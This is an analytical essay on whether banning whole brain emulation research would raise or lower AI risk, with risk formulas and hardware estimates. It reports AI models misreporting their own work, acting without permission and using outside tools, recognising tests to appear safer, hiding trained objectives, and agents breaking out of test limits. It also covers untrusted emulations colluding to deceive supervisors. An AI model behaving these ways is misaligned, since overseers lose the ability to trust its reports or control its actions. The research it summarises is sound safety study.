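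The historical record doesn't settle whether emulation research would feed brain-inspired AI. AI has taken some ideas from neuroscience. The units in artificial neural networks descend from the simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described in 1943, and Kunihiko Fukushima modelled an ancestor of today's image-recognition networks on findings about the visual cortex of cats. Neither idea required a connectome or an attempt to copy a whole brain. The forum post says that little seems to have flowed from brains to AI, and attributes this to neuroscience not having got very far yet. That explanation may be right, but we would also expect little spillover if brains contained few mechanisms that AI developers could use.

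### Byrnes's case for brain mapping

In his exchange with the post's author, Byrnes agrees that a project aimed at a true human emulation would probably produce dangerous capabilities first. He disagrees about brain mapping, which he defended in a 2023 post as good for AI safety. He argues that AI developers would learn different things from different parts of the brain.

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm. If people understood it well enough to run something similar on a computer, they could build powerful AI. Human drives, including loneliness and compassion, come from other structures, which he calls the "Steering Subsystem". These contain a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function. Someone who wanted a brain-like AGI to care about people would need to know how these groups work, while someone who only wanted to make AI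 more capable could mostly ignore them.

Byrnes thinks a connectome would add little to what scientists can already learn about the cortex. Because the same patterns repeat across the cortex, a laboratory can study a tiny sample on a small grant, and thousands of such studies have been published. The circuits behind the drives don't repeat in this way. Byrnes estimates that specialists characterise about ten of these groups of neurons each year. At that rate, the work would take 300 years if there are 3,000 groups. A whole-brain map could show researchers which groups to study first, though it would not explain them.

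A scan might in principle reveal what an animal knows, but Byrnes sees little danger in that because large models are already very good at applying existing knowledge. In his view, the sensitive information is how the animal learns and solves unfamiliar problems.

The post's author replies that his argument was never mainly about mapping. He agrees that a map alone would not produce an emulation, and says he does not know whether it would help AI developers. The human cortex might differ from the mouse cortex in some way that gives developers new ideas. He also doubts that anyone can pick out the safe projects in advance, because grant-makers have funded work in the name of AI safety that he thinks turned out to be harmful.

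This reflects a disagreement about strategy. The author wants to delay AGI as long as possible and hopes treaties, professional norms and social stigma could gain a lot of time. Byrnes thinks stopping the relevant basic research everywhere is extremely unlikely, so he would accept a small chance of speeding up AGI in return for a better chance of learning how to give it good motives. A ban on brain mapping appeals much more to someone who shares the author's hope. If Byrnes is right, a ban would stop the research most useful for safety, while small studies of the cortex would continue.

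That conclusion depends on his view of the brain. If the cortex is less uniform than he thinks, a large map could reveal more about learning than small studies do. A map of human drives would be useful for safety only if AGI were enough like a brain. It is less clear how developers of large models would use it.

### Flourish and the limits of a ban

A company called Flourish is already trying to make AI from brain research on a large scale. Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, and Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist, founded it in 2025, and it has raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion. About a fifth of the money came from Jeff Bezos and the rest from investors including Alphabet's venture arm, GV, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026). The $500 million is more than 140 times Eon Systems' seed round and, by one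 of the estimates given earlier, about as much as the world spends on basic neuroscience in a year.

Flourish wants AI that uses far less electricity. It says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times more energy than a human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that consumption more than tenfold. It plans to equip its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, small groups of neurons that scientists believe are important in processing information. One of its neuroscientists, quoted in the forum post, wants to use the data to help discover the brain's "core algorithm". Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it plans to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices.

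These plans show that investors will fund the use of brain mechanisms in AI predicted in the post. Flourish has announced goals and funding but no brain-derived algorithm that outperforms a large model, so the plans do not yet show that the approach works. The company is trying to learn how the cortex learns, which is the knowledge Byrnes considers dangerous, and it did not need an emulation project to start.

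A ban on running human emulations would not affect Flourish, and neither would a ban on research meant to copy a person, because the company wants to use the brain's mechanisms, not anyone's memories. Restrictions on synapse-level scanning could affect it, but a rule that covered only whole brains or only human tissue might not, since cortical columns are small and mice also have a cortex. To be sure of stopping the company's research, a law would have to prohibit synapse-level scanning of even small animal samples, or the use of such scans to design AI.

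An emulation ban could still affect Flourish indirectly. Emulation projects help pay for cheaper ways of mapping brains, and Flourish could use any that they publish. A ban would cut off some of these improvements. It would also put people who know how to image brain tissue out of work, and Flourish, which has more use for them than most AI companies do, would hire some of them. Whether the company ended up moving faster or slower would depend on whether it had been more short of tools or of experienced staff.

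Flourish makes it harder to blame emulation research for future spillover. If the company would find a mechanism anyway, an emulation laboratory that finds it first has only made the discovery happen sooner. The more money goes directly into brain-inspired AI, the smaller that head start is likely to be, and the less a ban on emulation alone would delay such discoveries. Sandberg helped to host Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), where participants considered whether a much faster push for emulation could produce human-derived minds before unaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's. But in a faster push, researchers would publish more tools and partial results each year, and Flourish could start using them long before anyone had emulated a person.

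## Whether emulated people would have safer motives than non-human AI

People who want human-derived minds to arrive before AGI assume that those minds would be safer, as does the third premise of the argument against a ban. This assumption rests mostly on motives, because an emulated person and an AGI of equal ability could do much the same damage.

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considered three possible advantages of emulations and found reasons to doubt all of them. A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 27*, lists the three: people understand human behaviour better than they understand AI, emulations would inherit human values, and the rise from human-level to superhuman intelligence might be slower, which would leave more time to correct mistakes.

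### The values an emulated person would inherit

In her talk on emulation, Salamon pointed out that values differ starkly even among animals, and that the range of possible values seems much wider still. Human values occupy a small part of that range. A powerful mind with goals from outside that part might have no reason to leave people alone. An emulated person would start with human values, remember being hungry and ashamed, and probably have friends or children to worry about. In a 2011 mailing-list discussion, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, one contributor called human motivation "messy and unreliable, but also a fairly known factor".

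Bostrom replied that people are often not very nice, so human nature may be a poor template for a powerful mind. One member of the reading group suggested starting from elephants, which are intelligent but do not hunt or wage war, and another answered that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

The essay *3. Uploading* objects that having human values is different from caring about other people's. Stalin had human values, and people need locks and police to protect them from others who have human values too. The essay argues that an aligned agent would have no selfish desires and would preserve itself only to keep helping others. No upload would meet this standard, since even the best parents fall short of it.

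No existing AI clearly meets that standard either, and the premise only requires emulations to be safer than the alternative. Emulations probably pose less risk of extinction. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill everyone as a side effect of some other project, while a human tyrant usually wants people to rule. According to the essay, an uploaded dictator probably would not settle for a virtual palace with virtual servants, because dictators also want security, admiration and control over how others live. Human motives might therefore make extinction less likely and cruelty more likely. How someone ranks the two technologies depends partly on which outcome they fear more.

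An emulated ruler would not age. The career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours warns in its profile of emulation that digital people could lock in their values for a very long time, in the worst case under a stable totalitarian government.

An emulated person with human values would also dislike captivity. The essay predicts that uploads would resent being slaves or second-class citizens as much as anyone would, and it proposes giving them human rights, with all copies of a person sharing that person's single vote. If a company owned an emulated engineer and ran her without pay, her ordinary human motives would give her a good reason to escape. Whether she was safe to others would therefore depend on how people treated her as well as on whom they had copied.

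### Choosing whom to copy

Psychologists know a great deal about people, and Salamon suggested in her 2011 abstract that developers could use this knowledge to prepare before the first emulation runs. Developers could select candidates and use mechanism design, the part of economics concerned with rules that lead self-interested people to do what the designer wants. For example, two emulated accountants might each earn a reward for reporting the other's fraud. Such rules are harder to plan for an AI if nobody knows what it will respond to.

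Former colleagues of a candidate for emulation also know how she treated junior staff and whether she admitted her mistakes. Once she was software, developers could add to this record by repeatedly restarting her from the same saved state and placing her in the same difficult situation. In her talk, Salamon compared the possible result to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that a guard could watch any inmate. She called the vision dystopian and thought moral objections might prevent it.

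The choice of candidates would be narrower than this suggests. If scanning destroys the brain and the law allows it only after death, the first candidates will come from the few people who arranged to have their brains preserved. Those willing to go first are likely to be unusually tolerant of risk and, judging by the survey on Machiavellianism, may be unusually ruthless. Whoever selects the candidates will also have their own aims. An army, for example, might pick someone brave and obedient, whose emulation would be safer for the army's commanders but not for anyone else.

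Bostrom objected that this knowledge of psychology covers ordinary people, and that nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave. He added that an AI designed to be easy to understand might be more predictable than a brain. That second point applies poorly to today's large models, which their makers only partly understand.

### Power, speed and isolation

Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would live in circumstances nobody has experienced before, and 80,000 Hours doubts that the copy would necessarily keep that person's motives.

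Speed alone could change an emulated person a great deal. If she ran 1,000 times faster than a biological brain, a colleague who took one minute to answer a question would keep her waiting for almost 17 hours. She would live through 1,000 years in one calendar year, and no psychologist has studied anyone with even 130 years of memories. Developers could give her company by running other emulations at the same speed. They could also slow her down and use the same hardware to run more emulations, such as ten at about 100 times human speed instead of one at 1,000 times. Keeping her life closer to an ordinary one would let developers rely more on what they knew about her, but they would gain less from her speed.

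Saved copies offer another partial answer. Salamon observed that an emulation could save a copy of herself at peak productivity and later restart from it. Restarting would restore motives that people had already tested but erase everything she had learned since. She could leave notes for the restarted copy, but a researcher with ten years of notes to catch up on would lose much of the benefit of restarting. Salamon also joked that Big Brother could use restarts to keep people's goals as he wanted them.

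The main concern in the uploading essay is power. People behave tolerably well when nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else and the law can usually reach them. A criminal with superhuman abilities would escape those limits, and according to the essay, even a very moral person might become a controlling autocrat. Several uploads could also race to enhance themselves, and one with an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against one with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000.

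To prevent this, the author would restrict enhancement or attach conditions to it, such as supervision by an aligned superintelligence or a loss of mental privacy. This reverses the usual recommendation, because people would need to align AI first to make uploading safe. The author considers uploading without aligned AI more dangerous than AI without uploading. That ranking depends heavily on uploads being able to improve themselves quickly. If they can't, an upload is a fast-thinking person with many copies, who could still become very powerful, but only by methods people recognise, such as making money, hacking or recruiting allies.

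### What a small copying error could remove

Bostrom noted that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to be economically useful. For example, a copied engineer could design bridges as well as before but no longer care about the people who cross them.

If Byrnes is right that compassion arises outside the cortex, an emulation that copied the cortex well but the rest of the brain poorly could keep most of a person's knowledge and lose her compassion. Most current models also leave out slow chemical signals, and an emulation that did the same could get her moods wrong. Neurologists have seen a related pattern in some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, who still do well on intelligence tests but have poorer judgement and less concern for others.

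Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggested that early emulations might "loosely resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs". Their developers would then alter them step by step to make them more productive, often in ways never seen in a living brain. The result would be similar to the partial emulations that worry critics of the research.

If an emulated person lost the ability to do arithmetic, her employer would soon notice, but a loss of remorse might not show until she had a chance to hurt someone and get away with it. Developers could not compare her with the original person, who would be dead. Friends could interview her, but if her memories were intact, she would know how she used to answer moral questions and could give the same answers.

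Most copying errors would probably leave an emulated person confused, apathetic or unable to function, rather than competent but malicious. Someone that impaired is not much of a threat. The danger is that developers would repair or discard the copies that could not work and keep those that could. The remaining errors would tend to be ones that do not affect the person's ability to work, which could include changes to their motives.

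### Editing and selection among copies

Some supporters of emulation see the brain's untidiness as a safety feature. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that changing one part usually disturbs the rest. An emulated person could not easily rewrite herself to be twice as clever, so people would have more time to notice if she was becoming dangerous. Bostrom's guide gives further reasons why progress after the first emulations might be slow. Emulations might need so much hardware that little would be left for a sudden expansion, and they might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer. But he was not sure that progress would be slower, or that slower progress would be better overall, since it could leave several rival powers competing.

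Tangled code does not prevent improvement by trial and error. Salamon pointed out that evolution improved brains this way and that people could do the same with emulations. A company could make 1,000 copies of an emulated mathematician, alter each one slightly at random, give them all a difficult exam and start the next round from the best ten. Once it found a version that worked, it could copy it onto all its computers at once. Salamon warned that brains "can become inhuman fast" once editing begins. In this example, the exam would not measure kindness or honesty, so those traits could drift unnoticed.

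Most random changes to a brain would do harm, so each round of changes would create hundreds of damaged minds along with any improved ones. Anyone with strong scruples about that would refuse to run the process, leaving it to people or uploads with fewer scruples. A careful group could wait between rounds and ask the improved minds to check how their values had changed, but it would fall behind a group that did not wait.

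Selection can change a population even if nobody edits a single mind. Suppose some emulations are reckless and the rest are cautious, and let p be the share that is reckless at the start. If each round of copying produces r times as many new copies of a reckless emulation as of a cautious one, then after n rounds

reckless ÷ cautious = (p ÷ (1 − p)) × rⁿ.

If 1% of emulations are reckless at the start and recklessness gives them a 10% advantage each round (r = 1.1), they would make up 54% of the population after 50 rounds and over 99% after 100. These numbers are only an illustration, and cautious emulations could have the advantage instead if customers saw that they made fewer expensive mistakes and ordered more copies of them. Selection favours whatever buyers can measure, so the traits most at risk are those that rarely show in daily work, such as how someone would behave if nobody could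 stop her.

Emulated people's loyalty to their own group could be as dangerous as recklessness. Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the whole. A worker who expects thousands of near-identical copies to carry on might agree to be deleted when her task ends, and a group whose members all agreed to this could use its hardware more efficiently than one whose members refused. Shulman argued that superorganisms' internal coordination would make them more capable of overriding human values, though it might also help to solve global coordination problems. Each member could be kind and honest within the group and still help it take over, much as decent soldiers have fought for conquering armies.

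### Russell's rejection and Hanson's reply

The AI researcher Stuart Russell briefly dismisses emulation in *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book about keeping control of intelligent machines. He argues that people would have roughly no chance of controlling a superintelligent being from outer space, and that the same reasoning applies to AI made by any method that guarantees people won't understand how it works. His examples include "souped-up electronic copies of human brains" and programs produced by simulated evolution. He does not discuss these methods further because, he writes, they are "so obviously a bad idea".

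Hanson, who had written a book about societies of emulations, quotes the passage in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible*. He replies that emulations are basically human minds with robot brains and bodies, and that anyone who rejects them because their objectives are opaque should also want people to stop having children, whose objectives are just as opaque.

A reader answered that people keep one another in check partly through prison and the threat of death, which may not work on emulations. If one copy commits a crime, a court would have to decide whether to punish only that copy or every copy. It is also unclear how biological police would restrain a population with so many advantages over them. The reader added that sociopaths are human too, but there are reasons not to give them power that do not apply to people in general.

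Hanson has the better argument about a single emulation running at about human speed, because societies already live with millions of people whose minds nobody can read. The reader is right about a million copies that think 100 times faster than the police. Russell was talking about enhanced copies like these, so the two sides disagree less than one would think from their tone.

Russell's argument also gives no reason to prefer today's large models, since a rule against minds that nobody fully understands would exclude them too.

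### Could untrustworthy emulations make trustworthy ones?

Shulman (2012) asks what a company should do if its first emulations are intelligent and productive but too unstable to trust. It could wait for better ones, but it might then lose an enormous advantage to a rival that did not wait. The longer the delay, the more likely it is that someone will deploy untrustworthy emulations widely. Shulman considers whether the flawed emulations could shorten the delay by doing the research needed to make better ones.

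Trustworthy emulations on hardware 100 times faster could do a human team's work about 100 times as fast, apart from delays caused by other software. Untrusted emulations would need human supervisors to stop them from escaping or sabotaging the project, and the supervisors would work at human speed. Shulman argues that the research could still speed up a great deal.

Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the amount by which supervision limits a project's speedup. If a fraction h of the original work must still be done at human speed and the rest goes 100 times faster, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/100) times as fast.

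| Share of the work that proceeds at human speed | Speed-up | Time needed for a ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 times | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 50 times | 10 weeks |
| 10% | 9 times | 13 months |
| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |

Even with fairly heavy supervision, flawed emulations could save years. Some of their work would be easy to check. For example, if an emulation wrote a program that traces neurons, people could run it on tissue that experts have already traced and count the mistakes.

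The plan is weakest at its last step, where supervisors have to decide whether a new emulation is trustworthy without a known correct answer to check against. Being able to recognise a humane emulation reliably would already solve much of the problem, and if supervisors can't do that, flawed emulations might pass on their defects or build in loyalty to themselves. Supervisors could ask several copies to check one another's work, but copies of the same mind could easily predict one another, so they might cooperate in deceiving the supervisors without communicating.

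Human supervisors might also pity the emulations. Workers who remember having families and ask to be let out would be persuasive, and if they can suffer, they may deserve release. A reader of the uploading essay suggested going further by using full access to an emulated brain to monitor and edit it until it is well aligned. The reader expected neuroscience to make this easier than aligning an unfamiliar artificial network, but called the idea dystopian and would accept it only if human survival depended on it.

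From the start, competition would make the plan harder to follow, because a company that couldn't wait for better emulations would also struggle to accept supervisors who made the project take 13 months instead of 5 weeks.

AI companies now face a similar question about non-human AI because they want to use models they do not fully trust in research on making later models safer. A large model is less likely than an emulated person to want a former life back, and its developers can stop it with fewer moral doubts. These differences make the model easier to supervise, but they do not show how it would behave unsupervised.

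### What anyone knows about the motives of current AI

The premise that non-human AI has unknown motives made more sense when people imagined AGI as an entirely new design. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, notes on an earlier part of Bostrom's book, warned that an AI built from only a few insights about the brain might be very different from a human.

Companies first train a large model to predict human writing, which teaches it to continue an apology, a threat or a sales pitch roughly as a person might. They then use examples and ratings to train it to act as a helpful assistant, and they increasingly reward it for completing long tasks, such as repairing software. Unlike an emulation, the model isn't a copy of anyone's mind, but it has learned patterns of human behaviour from millions of writers, and the later training strengthens some of those patterns and weakens others.

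People still disagree about whether a model has motives in the sense that a person does. Researchers can study the narrower questions of what a model tends to pursue and whether it conceals this, and experiments in 2025 made some progress on both.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a secret aim by training it to exploit known quirks in the automated scorers that rate a model's answers during training. One invented quirk was that the scorers rated recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes that did not need it. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its aim. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and breaking the model's internal activity into recognisable features. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. An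 audit can therefore uncover an aim that a model does not reveal, at least when the auditors have full access. But the researchers had planted this aim and left traces of it in the training data, and an aim that arose by accident might be harder to find.

Motives can also change in ways nobody intended. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without warning the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated test questions about 20% of the time, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave people. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI traced similar changes to internal features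 associated with morally dubious characters, and found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour.

These results fit the idea that a model has learned many human characters and that training shifts it from one towards another. That makes its behaviour less alien than the premise implies. But training that seems to concern only code can also give the model a bad character, roughly as a small copying error might change an emulated person.

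Behavioural tests can also overstate a model's safety, because the model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness affected its behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the test. All these experiments used models much less capable than the best ones of 2026.

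Tests can reveal problems with a current model's behavior, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its immediate predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult.

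The tests caught the problem before the public release but did not explain it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate what had caused the regression. The model might have learned that finishing the task matters more than obeying the user, or it might have misjudged what the user had allowed and then reported its work badly. These explanations predict different behaviour if the model had more power, and the published findings are not enough to tell which is right.

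The case also shows that a model's good record is weak evidence of how the next version will behave. A successor can be more capable and less honest, even if the same company trained it with similar methods. AI developers reported several other incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded the limits of their tests and gained access to outside computer systems.

Developers know a fair amount about how a model usually behaves and something about the internal causes, but they can't yet verify what it would do if it had far more power or was sure nobody was watching. The same is true of people, and voters and employers have often misjudged someone who behaved very well until she gained power. An emulated person might recognise a test as readily as a model does, and most people have practised concealing things all their lives.

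### Faithful emulations and flawed ones

80,000 Hours thinks emulations might be easier to interpret than other human-level AI, because people have so much experience of understanding human intelligence. That experience comes mostly from watching and talking to people at human speed. It would help a supervisor who worked alongside an emulated person, but would be much less useful for interpreting a recording of 86 billion simulated neurons. 80,000 Hours also expects more warning of emulation than of other AI, since researchers will very probably emulate worms first. It is reasonably confident that research on governing emulation matters, but unsure whether speeding up the technology would be good. It knew of nobody working full time on that question.

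The case for safer motives is fairly strong for a faithful emulation of a well-chosen person, if nobody edits her and she runs at close to human speed, has company and has rights worth protecting. People could tell from decades of her past conduct roughly what she wanted and what she would refuse to do. An AGI with similar abilities and only a few months of test results would be harder to trust. Her advantage would shrink as she gained copies and speed, because her past conduct would become less relevant. Whether her presence would make later non-human AI safer is a separate question, and the answer depends on which arrives first.

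There is no clear reason to think a flawed emulation would be safer than a current AI model, and she could well be more dangerous. If her drives were damaged, or her developers had spent years altering her to work harder, the good character of the person she was copied from would be poor evidence of how she would behave. She might keep the human wish to survive and be free without the restraint that usually goes with it. Current models have at least been trained in how to treat people and have a large record of ordinary use, and their developers can compare each version with the last.

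The third premise is therefore plausible for faithful emulations but weak for flawed ones. The first useful emulations are likely to be flawed, because researchers are much closer to copying the brain's wiring than the drives, slow chemical signals and learning rules that a faithful emulation would also need. If a ban stopped these flawed emulations and some of the effort moved to non-human AI, the ban would not clearly replace safer minds with more dangerous ones.

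## How the order of arrival changes the total risk

Emulating people before building non-human AI would not necessarily make the world safer, even if the first emulations were faithful copies with good motives. Non-human AI could still follow, in what Bostrom calls a second transition, and add its own dangers to those of emulation. "Risk" here means the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent worldwide tyranny.

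### Two dangerous steps in place of one

If non-human AI comes first, there may be only one dangerous step. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligent AI with good goals would be powerful enough to remove later dangers, presumably including those of emulation. Emulated people might be no smarter than the people they were copied from, so nobody can count on them to remove the dangers of AI.

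Suppose the arrival of emulation carries a risk a, and the later arrival of AI carries a risk b for a world that has survived the first step. The total risk if emulation comes first is

E = a + (1 − a) × b.

Let N be the total risk if non-human AI comes first, and suppose, for illustration, that N is 20%. If the arrival of emulation carries a risk of 5%, having emulation first is safer only if b, the risk from AI arriving after it, is below about 16%. Emulated people would therefore have to make the arrival of AI about a fifth less dangerous. If emulation carries a risk of 15%, b has to be below about 6%. So even if emulation is less risky than AI, at 15% against 20%, having it first could still increase the total risk.

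*Superintelligence 27* summarises several reasons Bostrom gave to expect a milder transition to AI if emulation came first. A new AI would cause less of an explosion in a society that already had many fast minds. Emulated people might find AI easier to control because the gap in ability would be smaller, and if they were also cleverer than biological people, they might be better at solving the control problem. The group that led in emulation could also extend its lead, which would let it develop AI without pressure from rivals.

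The first of these reasons is weaker if emulations need a lot of hardware. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the chips needed to run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current frontier model. A society with enough computers for a large emulated population would have a lot of computing power that a hostile AI could take over. McAleese adds that cheap, plentiful hardware lets more groups build superintelligence, including small ones that can't afford safety staff.

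Bostrom concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk of both transitions is unclear. He thought promoting emulation made more sense for people who doubt that biological humans can work out how to control AI, and for people who worry less about brain-inspired AI and the second transition. It also makes more sense if emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time, presumably because promotion can change which comes first only if the timing is close. As of 2026, their expected arrival times are not close.

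### A four-year lead at 1,000 times human speed

Salamon thought a world with emulations would be unstable, but she also considered the present world unstable and expected it to end in controlled or uncontrolled superintelligence, totalitarianism or extinction. She thought emulation probably improved the odds of a good outcome, because emulated researchers could use the time before AGI to prepare for it.

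Her example is an arms race. The United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. Suppose a country with a similar lead develops emulation first and has enough hardware to run its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed. They would experience

4 calendar years × 1,000 = 4,000 subjective years

before the runner-up caught up, and could spend them designing safety measures. At 100 times human speed they would still have 400 years.

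Salamon also expected computers to seem slower to fast-thinking researchers. She cited a joke by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which says that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. To someone who thinks 1,000 times faster, 18 months would feel like 1,500 years. An experimental AI would also seem to run slowly to these researchers, so they could monitor it more easily. Since emulated people might live indefinitely and would already have been through one technological upheaval, Salamon thought they might take fewer risks with the next one.

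The 4,000 years depend on hardware far faster than what exists now. The memo estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mostly to hold the state of its synapses in memory, and would cost about $40,000 an hour to run. The model has to update its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips have to finish one update before any of them can start the next. At s times human speed, they have 100/s microseconds for each update. The neuron calculations alone take about 11 microseconds, so these chips can't reach 10 times human speed, and communication between them lowers the limit to about five times human speed. At 1,000 times human speed, the chips would have 0.1 microseconds for each update, less than a signal needs to cross the network and come back.

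At five times human speed, a four-year lead gives 20 subjective years. The memo's forecast is that 1% of the world's AI chips will be enough to run about 50 emulations at the end of 2027. Running 50 emulated researchers at that speed for four years would cost about $70 billion and produce roughly as much work as 250 biological researchers, whom a government could hire for a tiny fraction of that amount. The emulated team would still have one advantage, because a single mind could work on a problem for 20 subjective years without a break in its train of thought.

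These are rough estimates for today's chips. The memo's author worked on them with the AI model Claude, which wrote most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations. Electronic circuits can switch far faster than neurons fire, and if emulation takes several more decades, its developers may have chips designed for the job. Running at 1,000 times human speed may therefore become possible, but that speed would not guarantee the lead.

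Much AI safety research also involves experiments on models, and thinking faster doesn't shorten a training run. A researcher at 1,000 times human speed who started a three-month run would wait 250 subjective years for the result. She could run smaller experiments or do more theoretical work, and having to understand a system before building it might even make her AI safer. But she couldn't answer some questions about a model until it had been trained. The table applies Amdahl's law, the formula used earlier for supervised emulations, to a four-year lead.

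| Speed of the emulations | Share of the research that takes place in real time | Years of ordinary research done in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | None | 4,000 |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 364 |
| 1,000 times | 10% | 40 |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 8 |
| 5 times | None | 20 |
| 5 times | 10% | 14 |

Forty extra years of safety research would still be valuable. McAleese guesses that each year of such research lowers the risk from superintelligent AI by about one percentage point, starting from 50% in 2022. This is one person's estimate, and he assumed steady progress, but it suggests that the argument could hold even if Salamon's 4,000 years were cut to 40.

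Losing the lead itself would do more damage. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed reactors and processing plants to make a bomb. An emulation is a file, so a rival with enough chips could run a stolen copy immediately and at the same speed. The lead also has to be over everyone building dangerous AI, including those who never tried emulation. If a laboratory elsewhere is six months from AGI, a four-year lead in emulation provides only six months of preparation.

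The emulated researchers might also shorten the time available, because they could work on AGI as well as on its safety. McAleese considers the same problem for people with genetically enhanced intelligence and thinks they would probably help safety more, since trial and error may be enough to create a superintelligence, while making it safe takes foresight. That may be true of emulated people too, but a government in an arms race could assign most of its copies to building AGI.

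Four thousand years is also a long time for a society to avoid destroying itself. McAleese quotes an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If an emulated society faced the same risk per subjective century, 40 subjective centuries would carry a total risk of about 4%, all within four calendar years. A small research team would probably avoid this problem, but a whole civilisation of fast minds might not. Baum writes in Scientific American that uploads might solve global problems faster than biological people do, but that a few large bombs could kill them all if they all lived in a few giant cities.

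### Slower computers and stolen ones

Salamon's argument is strongest if hardware is plentiful when emulation arrives. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If the first emulation needs a whole data centre and runs at human speed, employers, courts and governments have years to adjust before there are millions of emulations.

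In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg built a simple model of how sudden the change might be. He assumed that emulation arrives once three things are ready: affordable computing power, scanning, and enough neuroscience to turn a scan into a working model. He generated 100,000 random scenarios and calculated the "overshoot" in each, meaning the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the technology arrived. He chose $1 million as roughly the price at which emulations start to compete with human workers.

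If computing power comes last, the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, so one emulation costs between $1 million and $1 billion. People would have plenty of warning, because they would see working emulations of animals for years before anyone could afford to emulate a human. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough can be sudden, and computers may be cheap enough by then to run thousands of emulations for $1 million, or billions in extreme cases. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take the extreme cases, and warned that the model largely reflected his own guesses.

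At present, computing power looks unlikely to come last, because AI companies are adding it much faster than neuroscientists are learning how synapses change. If that continues, emulation would arrive more suddenly. Plentiful hardware would give careful researchers a long subjective lead, which may lower b in the formula for E, but it would also make the arrival of emulation more dangerous, which raises a.

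Eckersley and Sandberg also thought, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would exist at the start. Sandberg's model suggests this could matter because, if scanning comes last, developers may have only a few scanned brains to copy, and a flaw in one person's character could be repeated across much of the emulated population.

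Eckersley and Sandberg tied the danger of emulation closely to computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time is easy to steal. An emulated person who could break into data centres could multiply without permission, and a government that feared this might attack first. Secure computers would also make it safer to develop emulation openly, whereas openness might increase the danger if computers are insecure. Eckersley and Sandberg saw some reason to expect good security, and tentatively recommended open research and free software. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents got into outside computer systems make that expectation harder to share.

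If they are right about timing, a ban that only delays emulation makes it more dangerous when it arrives, which is close to what Hanson feared in 1994. A ban would also tend to stop open projects first. Whether that matters much depends on how likely emulation would be to arrive before AI if there were no ban.

### How much a ban could change

A short calculation puts these effects together. Besides E and N, it needs three quantities:

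- p is the chance that emulation comes first if there is no ban.
- h is the share of that chance that a ban removes.
- d is the amount by which the ban changes N, for example by sending researchers to AI companies or by cutting off spillover.

Without a ban, the total risk is pE + (1 − p)N. With a ban, the chance that emulation comes first falls to p(1 − h), and in all other cases the risk is N + d. Subtracting the first total from the second gives

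change in risk = p × h × (N − E) + (1 − p + p × h) × d.

The first term is the effect of changing the order, and the second is the effect on AI whenever emulation does not come first.

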